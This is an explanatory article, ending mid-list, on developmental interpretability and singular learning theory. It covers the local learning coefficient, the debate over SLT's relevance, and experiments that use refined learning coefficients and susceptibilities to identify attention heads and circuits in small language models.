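# Testing developmental interpretability on real language models

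## What developmental interpretability claims, and why language models became its test

Developmental interpretability studies a neural network's internal structure by tracking how that structure forms during training. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that gradually lower its error on data (its loss). Most interpretability researchers study a network after training and try to identify the parts that carry out a given computation. In developmental interpretability, researchers save copies of the network throughout training and look for the moments when new structure appears. The approach is analogous to developmental biology, where following an embryo's growth helps explain the adult animal.

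Researchers were comparing such checkpoints before this programme existed. The programme differs from that earlier work in using singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about two decades to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, proposed applying SLT to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The research group Timaeus took up the idea in October 2023. In 2026, Timaeus joined with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to form a larger nonprofit, Resolution.

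Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It does this in layers, each containing several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Heads in different layers can combine into a circuit. The best known is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again. A head in an early layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Byron" is recorded as following "Ada". A head in a later layer matches the new "Ada" to that record and copies "Byron" forward as the prediction. Researchers at Anthropic, who described this circuit, found that it forms within a short stretch of training and leaves a small bump in the loss curve. That finding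 was one of the main inspirations for developmental interpretability.

### The local learning coefficient

Classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters changes its behaviour, but this fails in neural networks. For example, doubling the weights going into a neuron of the common ReLU type and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular, and the freedom to move parameters without effect is their degeneracy. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explained that this rescaling is everywhere and therefore rather boring. Singular learning theory (SLT) becomes interesting because different solutions to the same task have different kinds of degeneracy beyond this rescaling.

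The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this. For a trained network, V(t) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than t above the network's own. As t approaches zero, V(t) shrinks roughly in proportion to t^λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) states that λ equals d/2 if the data determine all d parameters of a model, and that every direction the data leave undetermined lowers λ.

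| Loss | Settings with loss below t | Volume V(t) | When t halves, V(t) falls to | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y², in the plane | a disc of radius √t | πt | 50% | 1 |
| x² alone, in the same plane (y between −1 and 1) | a strip of width 2√t | 4√t | about 71% | 1/2 |
| x⁴, on a line | an interval of length 2t^(1/4) | 2t^(1/4) | about 84% | 1/4 |

Where the loss looks like a sum of squares, the LLC is the number of squares divided by two, which gives the first two rows. The x⁴ case shows why counting is not enough in general. It has no free direction, since any movement away from zero raises the loss, but the bottom of the valley is so flat that the volume shrinks very slowly as the permitted loss falls. The LLC can also be read as the number of extra bits of precision needed when the permitted loss is halved, which is one bit in the first case, half a bit in the second and a quarter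 of a bit in the third.

In SLT, the LLC helps determine which solutions a Bayesian learner favors. The learner holds a probability distribution over all parameter settings, the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. Watanabe's free energy formula gives each region of parameter space a score after n data samples, approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the loss at the best setting in the region and λ is the LLC. The region with the lowest score ends up with nearly all the probability. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher. After 100 samples, the lower loss reduces the complex solution's score by 1 relative to the simple one's, but the higher LLC adds about 23, so the posterior concentrates on the simple solution. After 10,000 samples, the reduction is 100 and the addition is about 46, so the posterior concentrates on the complex one. The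 switch happens abruptly at around 4,200 samples and is called a phase transition in SLT.

### The 2023 agenda

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues turned this picture into a research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in phase transitions to make these "a valid organizing principle for interpretability". Researchers would study training one transition at a time and build an account of the final network from the sequence. Hoogland and colleagues argued that transitions demonstrably occur, are easy to spot because measurable quantities change sharply, and may well recur across networks, as organs do across mice. By detecting transitions, evaluators would know when and where to look inside a model. Ideally, developers could halt a training run as a dangerous capability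 began to form.

The authors acknowledged a gap in this argument. The free energy formula describes how a posterior changes as data accumulate, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves a single parameter setting downhill. Physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, and one SGD run is like one particle. They answered that both processes depend on the same loss landscape, so its geometry should shape both. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes deep learning researchers had described were phase transitions in SLT's sense. At that point they had verified the details only in the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions.

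They also listed four ways in which the programme could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, so that a few large structures such as induction heads would form this way while almost everything else accumulated gradually. They might be too frequent, with some part of the network in transition at nearly every moment and no good way to identify the transitions that matter. They might be too large, each involving most of the model, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Or they might be too isolated, so that nobody could fit the resulting structures together into an account of the final model. The authors were not equally confident about all four. For example, they could answer the concern that transitions might be too large by citing work in which networks reached excellent performance even though training was restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace.

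The plan began with six months of sanity checks. The team would complete the analysis of the toy model of superposition and repeat it for induction heads. It would then compare the known internal structure of a range of networks, from vision to code, with any transitions that appeared during training. The team wrote that by the end it should be clear "whether developmental interpretability has legs", with more refined tools to come afterwards.

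John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that the authors had undersold their case. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so outside observers have plenty of warning and can extrapolate where its behaviour is heading. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which makes transitions the most important points to detect for safety. This partly answers the worry that transitions are infrequent, because a rare one could still be dangerous. But the argument depends on transitions being sudden and on instruments detecting them in time. When another commenter asked about early detection, Murfet replied that in toy models the LLC seemed to move before training and test performance did, but it was unclear whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

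### Doubts that mathematics could not settle

The doubts in this debate are about how relevant Watanabe's theorems are to real networks. Nobody disputes the theorems themselves, and part of their foundation has now been checked by computer. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that a Resolution researcher directed AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a geometric result that SLT relies on, in about a week and some 600,000 lines of code.

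Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, that is, why they do well on data they have not seen. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, handles new images well, even though most of the functions it could express that fit the training images would fail on new ones. So something must bias networks towards simple functions. In Skalse's reconstruction, the SLT explanation is that the posterior concentrates on parameter settings with a low LLC, and that these settings have few effective parameters and so produce simple functions, which generalise. Skalse denies that the functions have to be simple. The function that a setting produces depends on the model's design, through what Skalse calls the parameter-function map, and SLT abstracts away from that map. One can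 therefore construct a learner in which the low-LLC settings produce the more complicated functions.

Skalse's example was a 15-parameter learner for polynomials of degree four, in which the constant term is a single parameter and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower LLC here than simpler polynomials that fit the same data point. Murfet was not sure. The volume definition in fact gives every such polynomial an LLC of 5/2, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whatever its value. Murfet still granted that a learner with the property Skalse wanted could exist, which is all the argument needs. Hoogland objected that the example is not typical, because its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting, while in neural networks degeneracy varies between settings and simpler functions tend to have more of it. Skalse thought this was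 probably true of neural networks, but it would still be an additional assumption about them that does not follow from SLT.

Murfet's main reply was that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but offers no deep reason why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Murfet added that some popular accounts of SLT had led readers to believe otherwise. For the time being, Murfet saw the value of the theory in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Skalse did not dispute this, having already named phase shifts as something SLT might help to explain. The exchange therefore did not refute developmental interpretability, but left it with more to prove. If no theorem guarantees that the LLC tracks simplicity in the ordinary sense, then only measurement can show whether it tracks anything meaningful inside a language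 model.

Skalse's other complaint was that SLT's main results hold in the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* also argues that in systems with very many parameters, the infinite-data approximation could be badly wrong at any realistic amount of data, with errors perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters. Murfet replied that the validity of the limit "is an empirical question". The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in the toy model of superposition, but it was still unclear whether it would be useful for language models.

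Vanessa Kosoy, who works on alignment theory, later reviewed the agenda post of Hoogland and colleagues and was favourable overall. Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, because it tries to understand deep learning directly and has a mathematical tool that may be suited to the job. But Kosoy found phase transitions too narrow a focus and would have put generalisation at the centre, since any alignment method has to generalise correctly from the data it gets. (Generalisation is where Skalse thinks SLT has least to offer.) Kosoy also thought the theory lacked a link from ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, to SGD or another practical algorithm, and an account of what distinguishes neural network architectures from singular models in general.

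Murfet had already told Skalse that there was no answer yet on architectures. In May 2024, Murfet told Filan that the theoretical question about SGD did not look likely to be solved soon, but might come to matter less. Even without a Bayesian interpretation, the LLC has a sensible meaning as a description of how the loss changes when one perturbs the weights. If it kept matching structures that researchers could confirm by other means, Murfet expected the missing proof to "seem a little bit academic". Hoogland gave a similar account to Filan (2024) in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, saying that SLT makes fairly concrete predictions about development in the Bayesian setting and that much of the work is testing whether they carry over to SGD.

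That is a reasonable position, but it depends entirely on experiments. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, an informal adviser to Timaeus, commented on its 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. He wanted stronger evidence for this theory because he had seen other elegant theories of deep learning, such as the neural tangent kernel (an account of very wide networks), turn out to explain rather little.

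### From toy models to language models

In its first progress update, in February 2024, Timaeus named two main uncertainties. The first was whether SLT is useful in deep learning at all, that is, whether researchers could estimate its central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models, especially language models. The second was whether structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions.

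Researchers had used an approximate sampling method to estimate the LLC accurately in networks of up to 100 million parameters. These were all deep linear networks, stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear steps in between, for which mathematicians can calculate the exact LLC and check the estimate against it. Researchers can't do this check for language models. Murfet told Filan that "we have basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate there, and he put more trust in changes in the LLC over training than in its absolute values.

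The toy model of superposition behaved as SLT predicts. In a language model of 3 million parameters, and in a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned linear regression, the team found "hidden" transitions by looking for changes in geometry. These transitions were not necessarily fast in training steps, so Timaeus began to speak of "developmental stages" instead. This was a significant concession, because the 2023 post had relied on sharpness to make transitions easy to find, and Wentworth's argument that transitions matter for safety also relies on it. Timaeus still concluded that enough important structure forms in discrete stages for the approach to be viable, and aimed to analyse GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by the end of the year.

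Moving to larger models takes more than computing power, because transitions in them can be hard to detect. Murfet gave Filan the example of a large model in which one part is going through a transition while another may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the overall loss keeps falling and shows no plateau. If stages exist in such a model, most of them must be local, confined to some of the weights and perhaps to some kinds of data, and a single number for the whole network will tend to miss them. Murfet said the relevance of phase transitions to very large models was still unknown. Preliminary results on the smallest version of GPT-2 showed stages that looked much like those of the 3-million-parameter model. The funding proposal of the same year describes extensive experience with models of millions of parameters and only limited experience at GPT-2's scale.

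Early in 2025 Timaeus published a review of its work that set out what would count as success. The group welcomed correct predictions about toy models but wrote that "this alone is not enough for the research to make a difference". It separated three questions. The scientific question was whether SLT's basic predictions hold in neural networks, which Timaeus considered largely settled by its papers on small models. The engineering question was whether the measurements can run on large models, and the group reported reaching billions of parameters. The alignment question was whether any of this work makes AI systems safer, and research on that had only just begun.

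For 2025, Timaeus planned to scale its techniques to models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions, which it expected to be enough to study state-of-the-art systems. It also expected new methods for discovering circuits within the year. By April, it aimed to finish two projects with the UK's AI Security Institute. One was on distinguishing memorised benchmark answers from generalisation, and the other was on how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal them. Timaeus also aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on current frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

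## Measuring single attention heads with the refined learning coefficient

In October 2024, researchers from Timaeus and the University of Melbourne released the refined LLC (rLLC), a version of the LLC that can detect local changes because it measures one component of a network at a time. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used it on the attention heads of a small language model. They found that heads with different functions have different rLLC curves over training, that measuring the rLLC on code distinguishes two heads that otherwise look alike, and that heads in the model's two layers form a previously undescribed circuit.

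### Estimating an LLC by sampling

Nobody can directly compute the volume of low-loss settings around a network with millions of parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, replaced the volume with an average that a computer can approximate:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss over the local posterior − loss at the trained setting)

The local posterior is a probability distribution over parameters w near the trained parameters w*. The probability of w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the loss, n is the number of data samples, and β, the inverse temperature, controls how heavily the loss counts. The localisation strength γ sets the penalty for distance from w*, which keeps the sampled parameters close to it. If many nearby parameters are almost as good as w*, the average loss over the posterior is only slightly higher than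 the loss at w*, and the estimated learning coefficient is low.

Simple cases show why the factor nβ is there. Without the γ term, the average loss for x² is 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For x⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. Both values match the LLCs from the volume definition.

The average has no formula in a real network, so Lau and colleagues estimated it by sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at w* and takes many small steps, each combining a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards w* and random noise. It computes the move towards lower loss on a small batch of data, so a step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. The researchers then average the loss along the path. The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/log n, but Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200, and took 200 draws from each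 of four independent runs of the sampler. With nβ at 30, an estimate of 30 means that the sampled settings have an average loss 1 higher than the trained network's.

To get from the LLC to the rLLC, Wang and colleagues made two changes, which they could use separately or together. They froze every weight outside one head, so that SGLD moved only that head's weights. They also swapped the data, computing both the sampling steps and the average loss on a different distribution, such as code from GitHub. The result then reflects how much of the information in the head matters for code. (Susceptibilities, a later tool, measure the response to a very small change in the data instead of a full swap.)

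### The 3M model and its five stages

The network has 3 million parameters and two layers with eight attention heads each. It has no multilayer perceptrons, which ordinary transformers place between attention layers. Researchers at Anthropic had used the same design to study induction heads. The model processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time and has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. It was trained for about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. The name 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, with both counts starting at zero.

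Both the model and its stages came from earlier work. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC of the whole network throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly went flat. This gave five stages:

- LM1: the model learns bigrams, or which token tends to follow which.
- LM2: it learns longer common sequences (n-grams), including some with gaps.
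- LM3: previous-token heads form, the first half of the induction circuit.
- LM4: induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier context.
- LM5: training converges.

For the first four stages, Hoogland and colleagues found a matching change in the model's behaviour or structure. But the stage boundaries are somewhat approximate. When Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on other datasets and raised nβ from 23 to 30, some boundaries moved slightly, which they thought was more likely caused by the new setting than by the data.

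### Telling heads apart by their curves

Wang and colleagues first had to establish what each head does without using the rLLC. They looked at where the head attends and which predictions worsen most when they replace its output with its average output (mean ablation). For each head, they collected the 1,000 worst-affected tokens from 100,000 text samples and sorted them by pattern. Most heads specialised in multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

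| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends almost entirely to the current token; its role is still unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 and 1:0 to 1:5 | predict memorised sequences, or close brackets and quotation marks |

This sorting involved some judgement. Automatic rules identified 98% of the tokens for head 1:5 as bracket-matching patterns, but only 23% of those for head 0:7, which the researchers classified as a bracket head after reading examples.

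The researchers then clustered the rLLC curves with four standard algorithms. When set to find two clusters in layer 1, three of the four separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. A random choice of two heads would pick the induction heads one time in 28. When set to find three clusters in layer 0, two of the four exactly recovered the previous-token, current-token and multigram groups. The other two grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads into two clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, and the usual measures of cluster quality are unreliable with only eight curves per layer.

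Three further training runs from different random starting points strengthen the layer 1 result. Wang and colleagues assigned the heads from these runs to the clusters found in the first run. In layer 1, the two-cluster split isolated exactly the induction heads in all three runs, even though two of the runs developed only one induction head. The layer 0 clusters transferred less well. The three-cluster split was correct in one run, grouped an extra head with the current-token head in another, and failed to separate the current-token head from the multigram heads in the third. Some runs also had no LM3, in the sense that the LLC of the whole model never fell.

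The rLLC also tracks how much a head has memorised. Among multigram heads, the final rLLC correlates with the number of different multigrams attributed to the head, with an r² of 0.78 across five heads in layer 0 and 0.81 across six heads in layer 1. These are small samples, but the correlations fit the interpretation of the LLC as a description length. The induction and bracket-matching heads in layer 1 also fit it, since they follow short rules and have low rLLCs.

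Hoogland conceded to Filan that "a bunch of other techniques" could probably cluster the heads too, and the appendices support this. Ablation scores over training single out the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7, though they separate 1:6 less clearly. They also show unusual behavior in head 0:0 early in training, which the rLLC mostly missed. Replacing each head's output with its output on a random other text gave a final ranking of the heads very close to the rLLC ranking, and ablation generally takes less compute.

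The other natural alternative to the LLC is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes curvature at a single point. Its trace (the sum of the curvatures) showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4 but not the one between LM2 and LM3, and the trace for one induction head looked much like those for the multigram heads. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, a related quantity, had a similar shape with more noise. The Hessian's rank was not useful. One way of estimating it gave values between about 8,310 and 8,350 throughout training, and another gave values around 22,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that the LLC outperforms all three, but they compared the curves by eye and warned that their rank estimates may have been poor.

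### Two induction heads that differ on code

On the full training data, induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 end with nearly identical rLLCs. Wang and colleagues predicted that measuring on GitHub code would raise the rLLCs of induction heads, because code is full of repeated syntax and variable names, and lower those of heads that memorise English phrases. Both predictions were correct. On code, 1:6 also had a clearly higher rLLC than 1:7, which suggested that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition found in code.

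To check this, the researchers ablated each head and read the passages where the loss rose most. The passages for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, though this check compared selected examples rather than counting. A second check used timing. On code, the rLLC of 1:7 peaks several thousand training steps before that of 1:6. The researchers ablated one head at a time and measured how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they removed 1:6, this benefit from context appeared around the time the rLLC of 1:7 peaked, and when they removed 1:7, it appeared around the peak for 1:6. The rLLC had correctly indicated that the two heads form at different times.

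### The multigram circuit

Up to about LM3, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues suspected that its layers then begin to work together on harder sequences, displacing some of what single heads had memorised. To test this, they replaced the usual loss with a measure of how far the two-layer model's predictions diverged from those of a trained one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. From LM3 onwards, the resulting rLLC fell for the multigram heads in layer 0 while it was still rising for those in layer 1. This was surprising because ablations indicated that the layer 0 heads were involved in multigrams throughout training.

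Individual tokens supported the idea that information was moving. At step 8,500, head 0:0 was responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but head 1:0 had taken over by the end of training. Head 0:7 first affected words like "transactions" and ended up affecting the same closing brackets as head 1:5.

The most direct evidence concerns nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, where the model has to close the quotation first. The researchers used path patching, which isolates one route through a network. They ran the model with the layer 0 multigram heads ablated and saved the output of head 1:5. Then they ran the intact model and inserted only that output, so any change in loss had to come from what 1:5 receives from those layer 0 heads. The loss rose on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training that the rLLC had suggested. Patching also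 had an effect on simple brackets during LM4, but it was small by the end of training.

A different check used K-composition scores, which are computed from the weights alone and measure how strongly one head's attention depends on the directions in which an earlier head writes. From LM4 onwards, these scores rose together between the multigram heads of the two layers and fell between the layer 0 multigram heads and the induction heads.

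Hoogland described the circuit to Filan as "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", which goes further than the evidence. The path patching covers one layer 1 head on synthetic sentences in one training run. For the other layer 1 heads, the evidence is mostly composition scores, which show that a head is in a position to use another's output but not that it does. In the same interview, Hoogland also said, "We still don't fully understand this model." The rLLC showed where and when to look, and older methods then supplied the confirmation, roughly as promised in the 2023 agenda.

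### Whether the estimates are accurate

The true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so Wang and colleagues do not claim that the size of an rLLC estimate is accurate, but they believe the estimates rank heads correctly. Some earlier evidence was encouraging, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) found that SGLD agreed with a slower, standard sampler on a small network with two hidden layers. However, using small batches removes the guarantee that the estimates are unbiased.

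*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) later compared five samplers on deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known. Plain SGLD, which Wang and colleagues had used, was accurate at typical solutions, but its estimates were too low and noisier at the most degenerate ones. That bias would exaggerate the gap between a more and a less degenerate head without changing their order, but the noise could still reverse the order of heads with similar values. In the larger networks, SGLD also preserved the order of the true values over a narrower range of step sizes than RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adjusts the step for each parameter.

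Hitchcock and Hoogland then tried both samplers on an attention head in a four-layer language model. The rLLC curves from plain SGLD changed with the step size, and the sampler could return plausible but wrong values without warning. RMSProp-SGLD was more consistent and failed obviously when its step was too large. No one has yet proved that either sampler converges in such landscapes. The standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and even deep linear networks exceed it.

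The other problem is that the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checkpoints from the middle of training are probably not local minima, yet their curves consist mostly of such checkpoints. The sampler can drift from these checkpoints to settings with lower loss, which lowers the estimate for reasons unrelated to degeneracy. A large γ limits the drift, and Hoogland and colleagues used one to get stable estimates throughout training. However, a stable estimate can still be wrong, and a larger γ makes the result depend more on a distance the researcher chose. Swapping the data adds to the problem, since a network trained on the whole Pile might not be at a minimum for code.

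The findings about heads can still hold despite these problems if one falls back, as Murfet did, on interpreting the LLC as a measure of how the loss responds to perturbations of the weights. Wang and colleagues likewise compare it to a kind of ablation. But if the curves measure only this, their success is weaker evidence for singular learning theory, because researchers could have devised such a perturbation test without the theory.

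### Pythia-70M

The conference version of the paper includes one result on a larger model, Pythia-70M, which has about 23 times as many parameters as the 3M model. Pythia is a family of openly released language models with saved checkpoints. Wang and colleagues compared each head's rLLC on GitHub code with its rLLC on the Pile. One head in layer 2 stood out, and a direct measure of attention confirmed that it was the model's only previous-token head. The heads in layer 3 had formed two groups by the end of training. The group with the higher relative values on code consisted of induction heads, with head 3:2 as an exception, according to a standard test of whether a head attends to the right place in a repeated sequence.

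The measurement therefore worked on an ordinary transformer that includes multilayer perceptrons. It located the induction circuit, which researchers could already find with the same attention scores used to check the result. Wang and colleagues did not report a multigram circuit or any other new structure in Pythia-70M.

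## Susceptibilities and the "embryology" of a small language model

Measuring the rLLC on code meant replacing all of the data at once. In *Structural Inference* (April 2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues at Timaeus introduced the susceptibility, a measurement that needs only a very small change in the data. It is named after the quantity in physics that describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. Here, the "field" is a slight shift in the training data, and the response is a change in the expected loss associated with one attention head. They tried it on the 3M model, whose induction circuit was already known.

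### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Suppose a researcher replaces a small fraction h of the training data with GitHub code. If a parameter setting w has loss L(w) on the original data and L′(w) on code, its loss on the mixture is L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w). The local posterior shifts towards settings that do relatively well on code. This changes the average of φ, the rise in the original loss when only the head's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ.

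One could measure this by sampling the posterior again for the new data, but a short calculation makes that unnecessary. The posterior weights each setting by exp(−nβL(w)), so adding hΔL(w) to the loss multiplies that weight by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), or about 1 − nβhΔL(w) when h is small. Because probabilities have to sum to one, a setting gains probability only if its ΔL is below the average. The average of φ therefore changes by −nβh times the covariance of φ and ΔL, and dividing by nβh gives:

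χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL) = −[average of (φ × ΔL) − (average of φ) × (average of ΔL)]

Every term on the right comes from the original posterior, which SGLD can sample, so researchers don't need to retrain the network. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies susceptibilities to models that score other models' answers, traces the formula to the standard result in physics that a system's spontaneous fluctuations determine how it responds to a weak push.

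The shift can be as small as making one token slightly more common in one context, such as "ength" after "wavel". In that case, ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss over all tokens. Here is a simplified calculation with three samples from the posterior:

| Sample | φ (rise in overall loss) | Rise in the token's loss beyond the average rise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
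| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.093 |

The covariance is 0.093 − 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.013, so the susceptibility is about −0.013. Baker and colleagues based their per-token estimates on 100 draws from each of four runs of the sampler.

### Expression and suppression

The negative value in this example means that changes to the head that hurt the model's predictions overall hurt its prediction of this token even more. Baker and colleagues infer that the head helps predict the token, and they call this expression. They interpret a positive susceptibility as suppression, where the head makes the model less likely to predict the token, perhaps by favouring a different continuation.

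The second interpretation is less secure than the first. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, note that a head's susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution, so the sign only compares a token with the average token. Suppose a token's loss does not change in the three samples above. Its loss still falls by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 relative to the average, which gives a susceptibility of about +0.007. The positive sign would suggest that the head suppresses this token, although the head has no effect on it.

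Baker and colleagues tried two other ways to measure whether a head really helps or opposes a token. They first used ablation, setting a head's output to zero and recording the change in each token's loss. For two heads, on code and on mathematics problems, the correlation with susceptibility was negligible, and the correlation with the token's ordinary loss was also very small. They then tested whether a head's output weights directly raise or lower a token's score. This relationship was very weak and its direction varied from head to head, so they rejected the connection they had hypothesised.

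Baker and colleagues take the ablation result as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. In one legal text, for example, the susceptibilities of head 1:4 highlighted repeated sequences that were not visible in the ablation results or the losses. But the result also counts against the terms "expression" and "suppression", since removing a head that helps to predict a token should normally make the prediction worse. One possible explanation is that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing head, which makes ablation misleading. For now, the terms are best treated as names for the sign of a covariance.

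Some other checks were more clearly favourable. Averaging the per-token values over a dataset should reproduce the susceptibility to that dataset, up to a factor of 10 set by the experiment. The two quantities had a correlation of 0.958, with a fitted factor of 9.8. The per-token values also depend on context. In scientific papers, head 0:0 has positive susceptibilities for "to" as an English word and negative ones for "to" in the LaTeX command for an arrow.

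The researchers considered sampling quality their main limitation, because little is known about how SGLD's settings affect susceptibilities. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that in Pythia-1B, a much larger model, the standard settings move each weight by several times its magnitude and change the model's predictions. Samples that far from the trained weights may describe a different network.

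### Finding the induction circuit in a table

Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities mainly for what they call structural inference. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They rescaled the columns so that no head dominated, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combination of columns along which the rows vary most, then the next such combination at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component links a pattern in the tokens to a pattern in the heads.

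| Component | Variance explained, layer 0 | Variance explained, layer 1 | Tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | all heads alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings against repeated sequences | the induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets, among other patterns | several bracket-matching heads, among others |

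The researchers interpret the first component as word segmentation, or finding where words begin and end. However, some of its uniformity may come from the way they estimate susceptibilities. The samples used to average φ vary only one head's weights, but those used to average ΔL vary every weight in the network. The average ΔL for a given token is therefore the same for all heads, and it enters each head's susceptibility multiplied by that head's average φ. If a token's prediction is fragile when the whole network changes, this term raises the token's susceptibility in every head, regardless of what the heads do.

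The main result is the second component, in which five heads have positive weights and all the others have negative weights. The five are the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in layer 0, and the two induction heads in layer 1. Choosing three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 at random would produce this grouping one time in 1,568. The same grouping by role appeared in three further training runs, in which different heads had taken on these roles. The basic description of an induction circuit leaves out the current-token head, whose role had been unclear in the rLLC work. Its consistent appearance in the group suggests that it belongs with the others.

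The second component explains only 0.39% of the variance, but it changed little when the researchers redrew their tokens ten times, which suggests that it isn't noise. Its share is small because the first component is so large. The second accounts for about 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. It is therefore the largest source of differences between heads, and a method for finding specialised heads should detect it.

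The result still falls short of discovering a circuit, because Baker and colleagues knew which heads to look for and PCA only groups heads that respond alike. Showing that one head uses another's output takes other methods, such as path patching. The third component is harder to interpret because there is no clear answer to compare it against. Earlier ablations had linked three of its five positively weighted heads to brackets, but the role of head 1:4 is unclear, and the researchers say only that the component seems "somewhat related" to bracket matching.

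The grouping was also less clean when Wang and Murfet did not rescale each head's column of the table. They describe the second component as a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model. Baker and colleagues also ran PCA on susceptibilities to whole datasets throughout training. This again distinguished the induction heads from the multigram heads in layer 1, but spread the induction circuit over two components.

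Wang and Murfet then tested whether the second component could be used to control training. They trained new models with the same architecture, weighting each token's loss according to its value on this component. When the tokens most associated with induction had zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When these tokens had four times their normal weight, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. This confirms that the component identifies tokens that drive the circuit's formation. But a researcher could find many of the same tokens by searching for repeated sequences, so the experiment does not show that susceptibilities were needed.

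### Drawing the network as it develops

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (August 2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues turned the same kind of table into pictures of the 3M model at four points in training. Each token in its context had a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers compared tokens to cells in an embryo and these lists to the cells' gene expression profiles. They drew the pictures with UMAP, an algorithm that plots points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Biologists also use it on gene expression profiles. Each picture contained about 260,000 tokens, coloured by type.

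The tokens form a long, thin shape that the researchers call the "rainbow serpent". Its length follows the first principal component, which explains 95.19% of the variance at the end of training when both layers share a table. Its thickness, from belly to back, follows the second. It develops as follows:

- **Step 900**, the end of stage LM1: the body is very thin, and the types of token are mostly mixed together.
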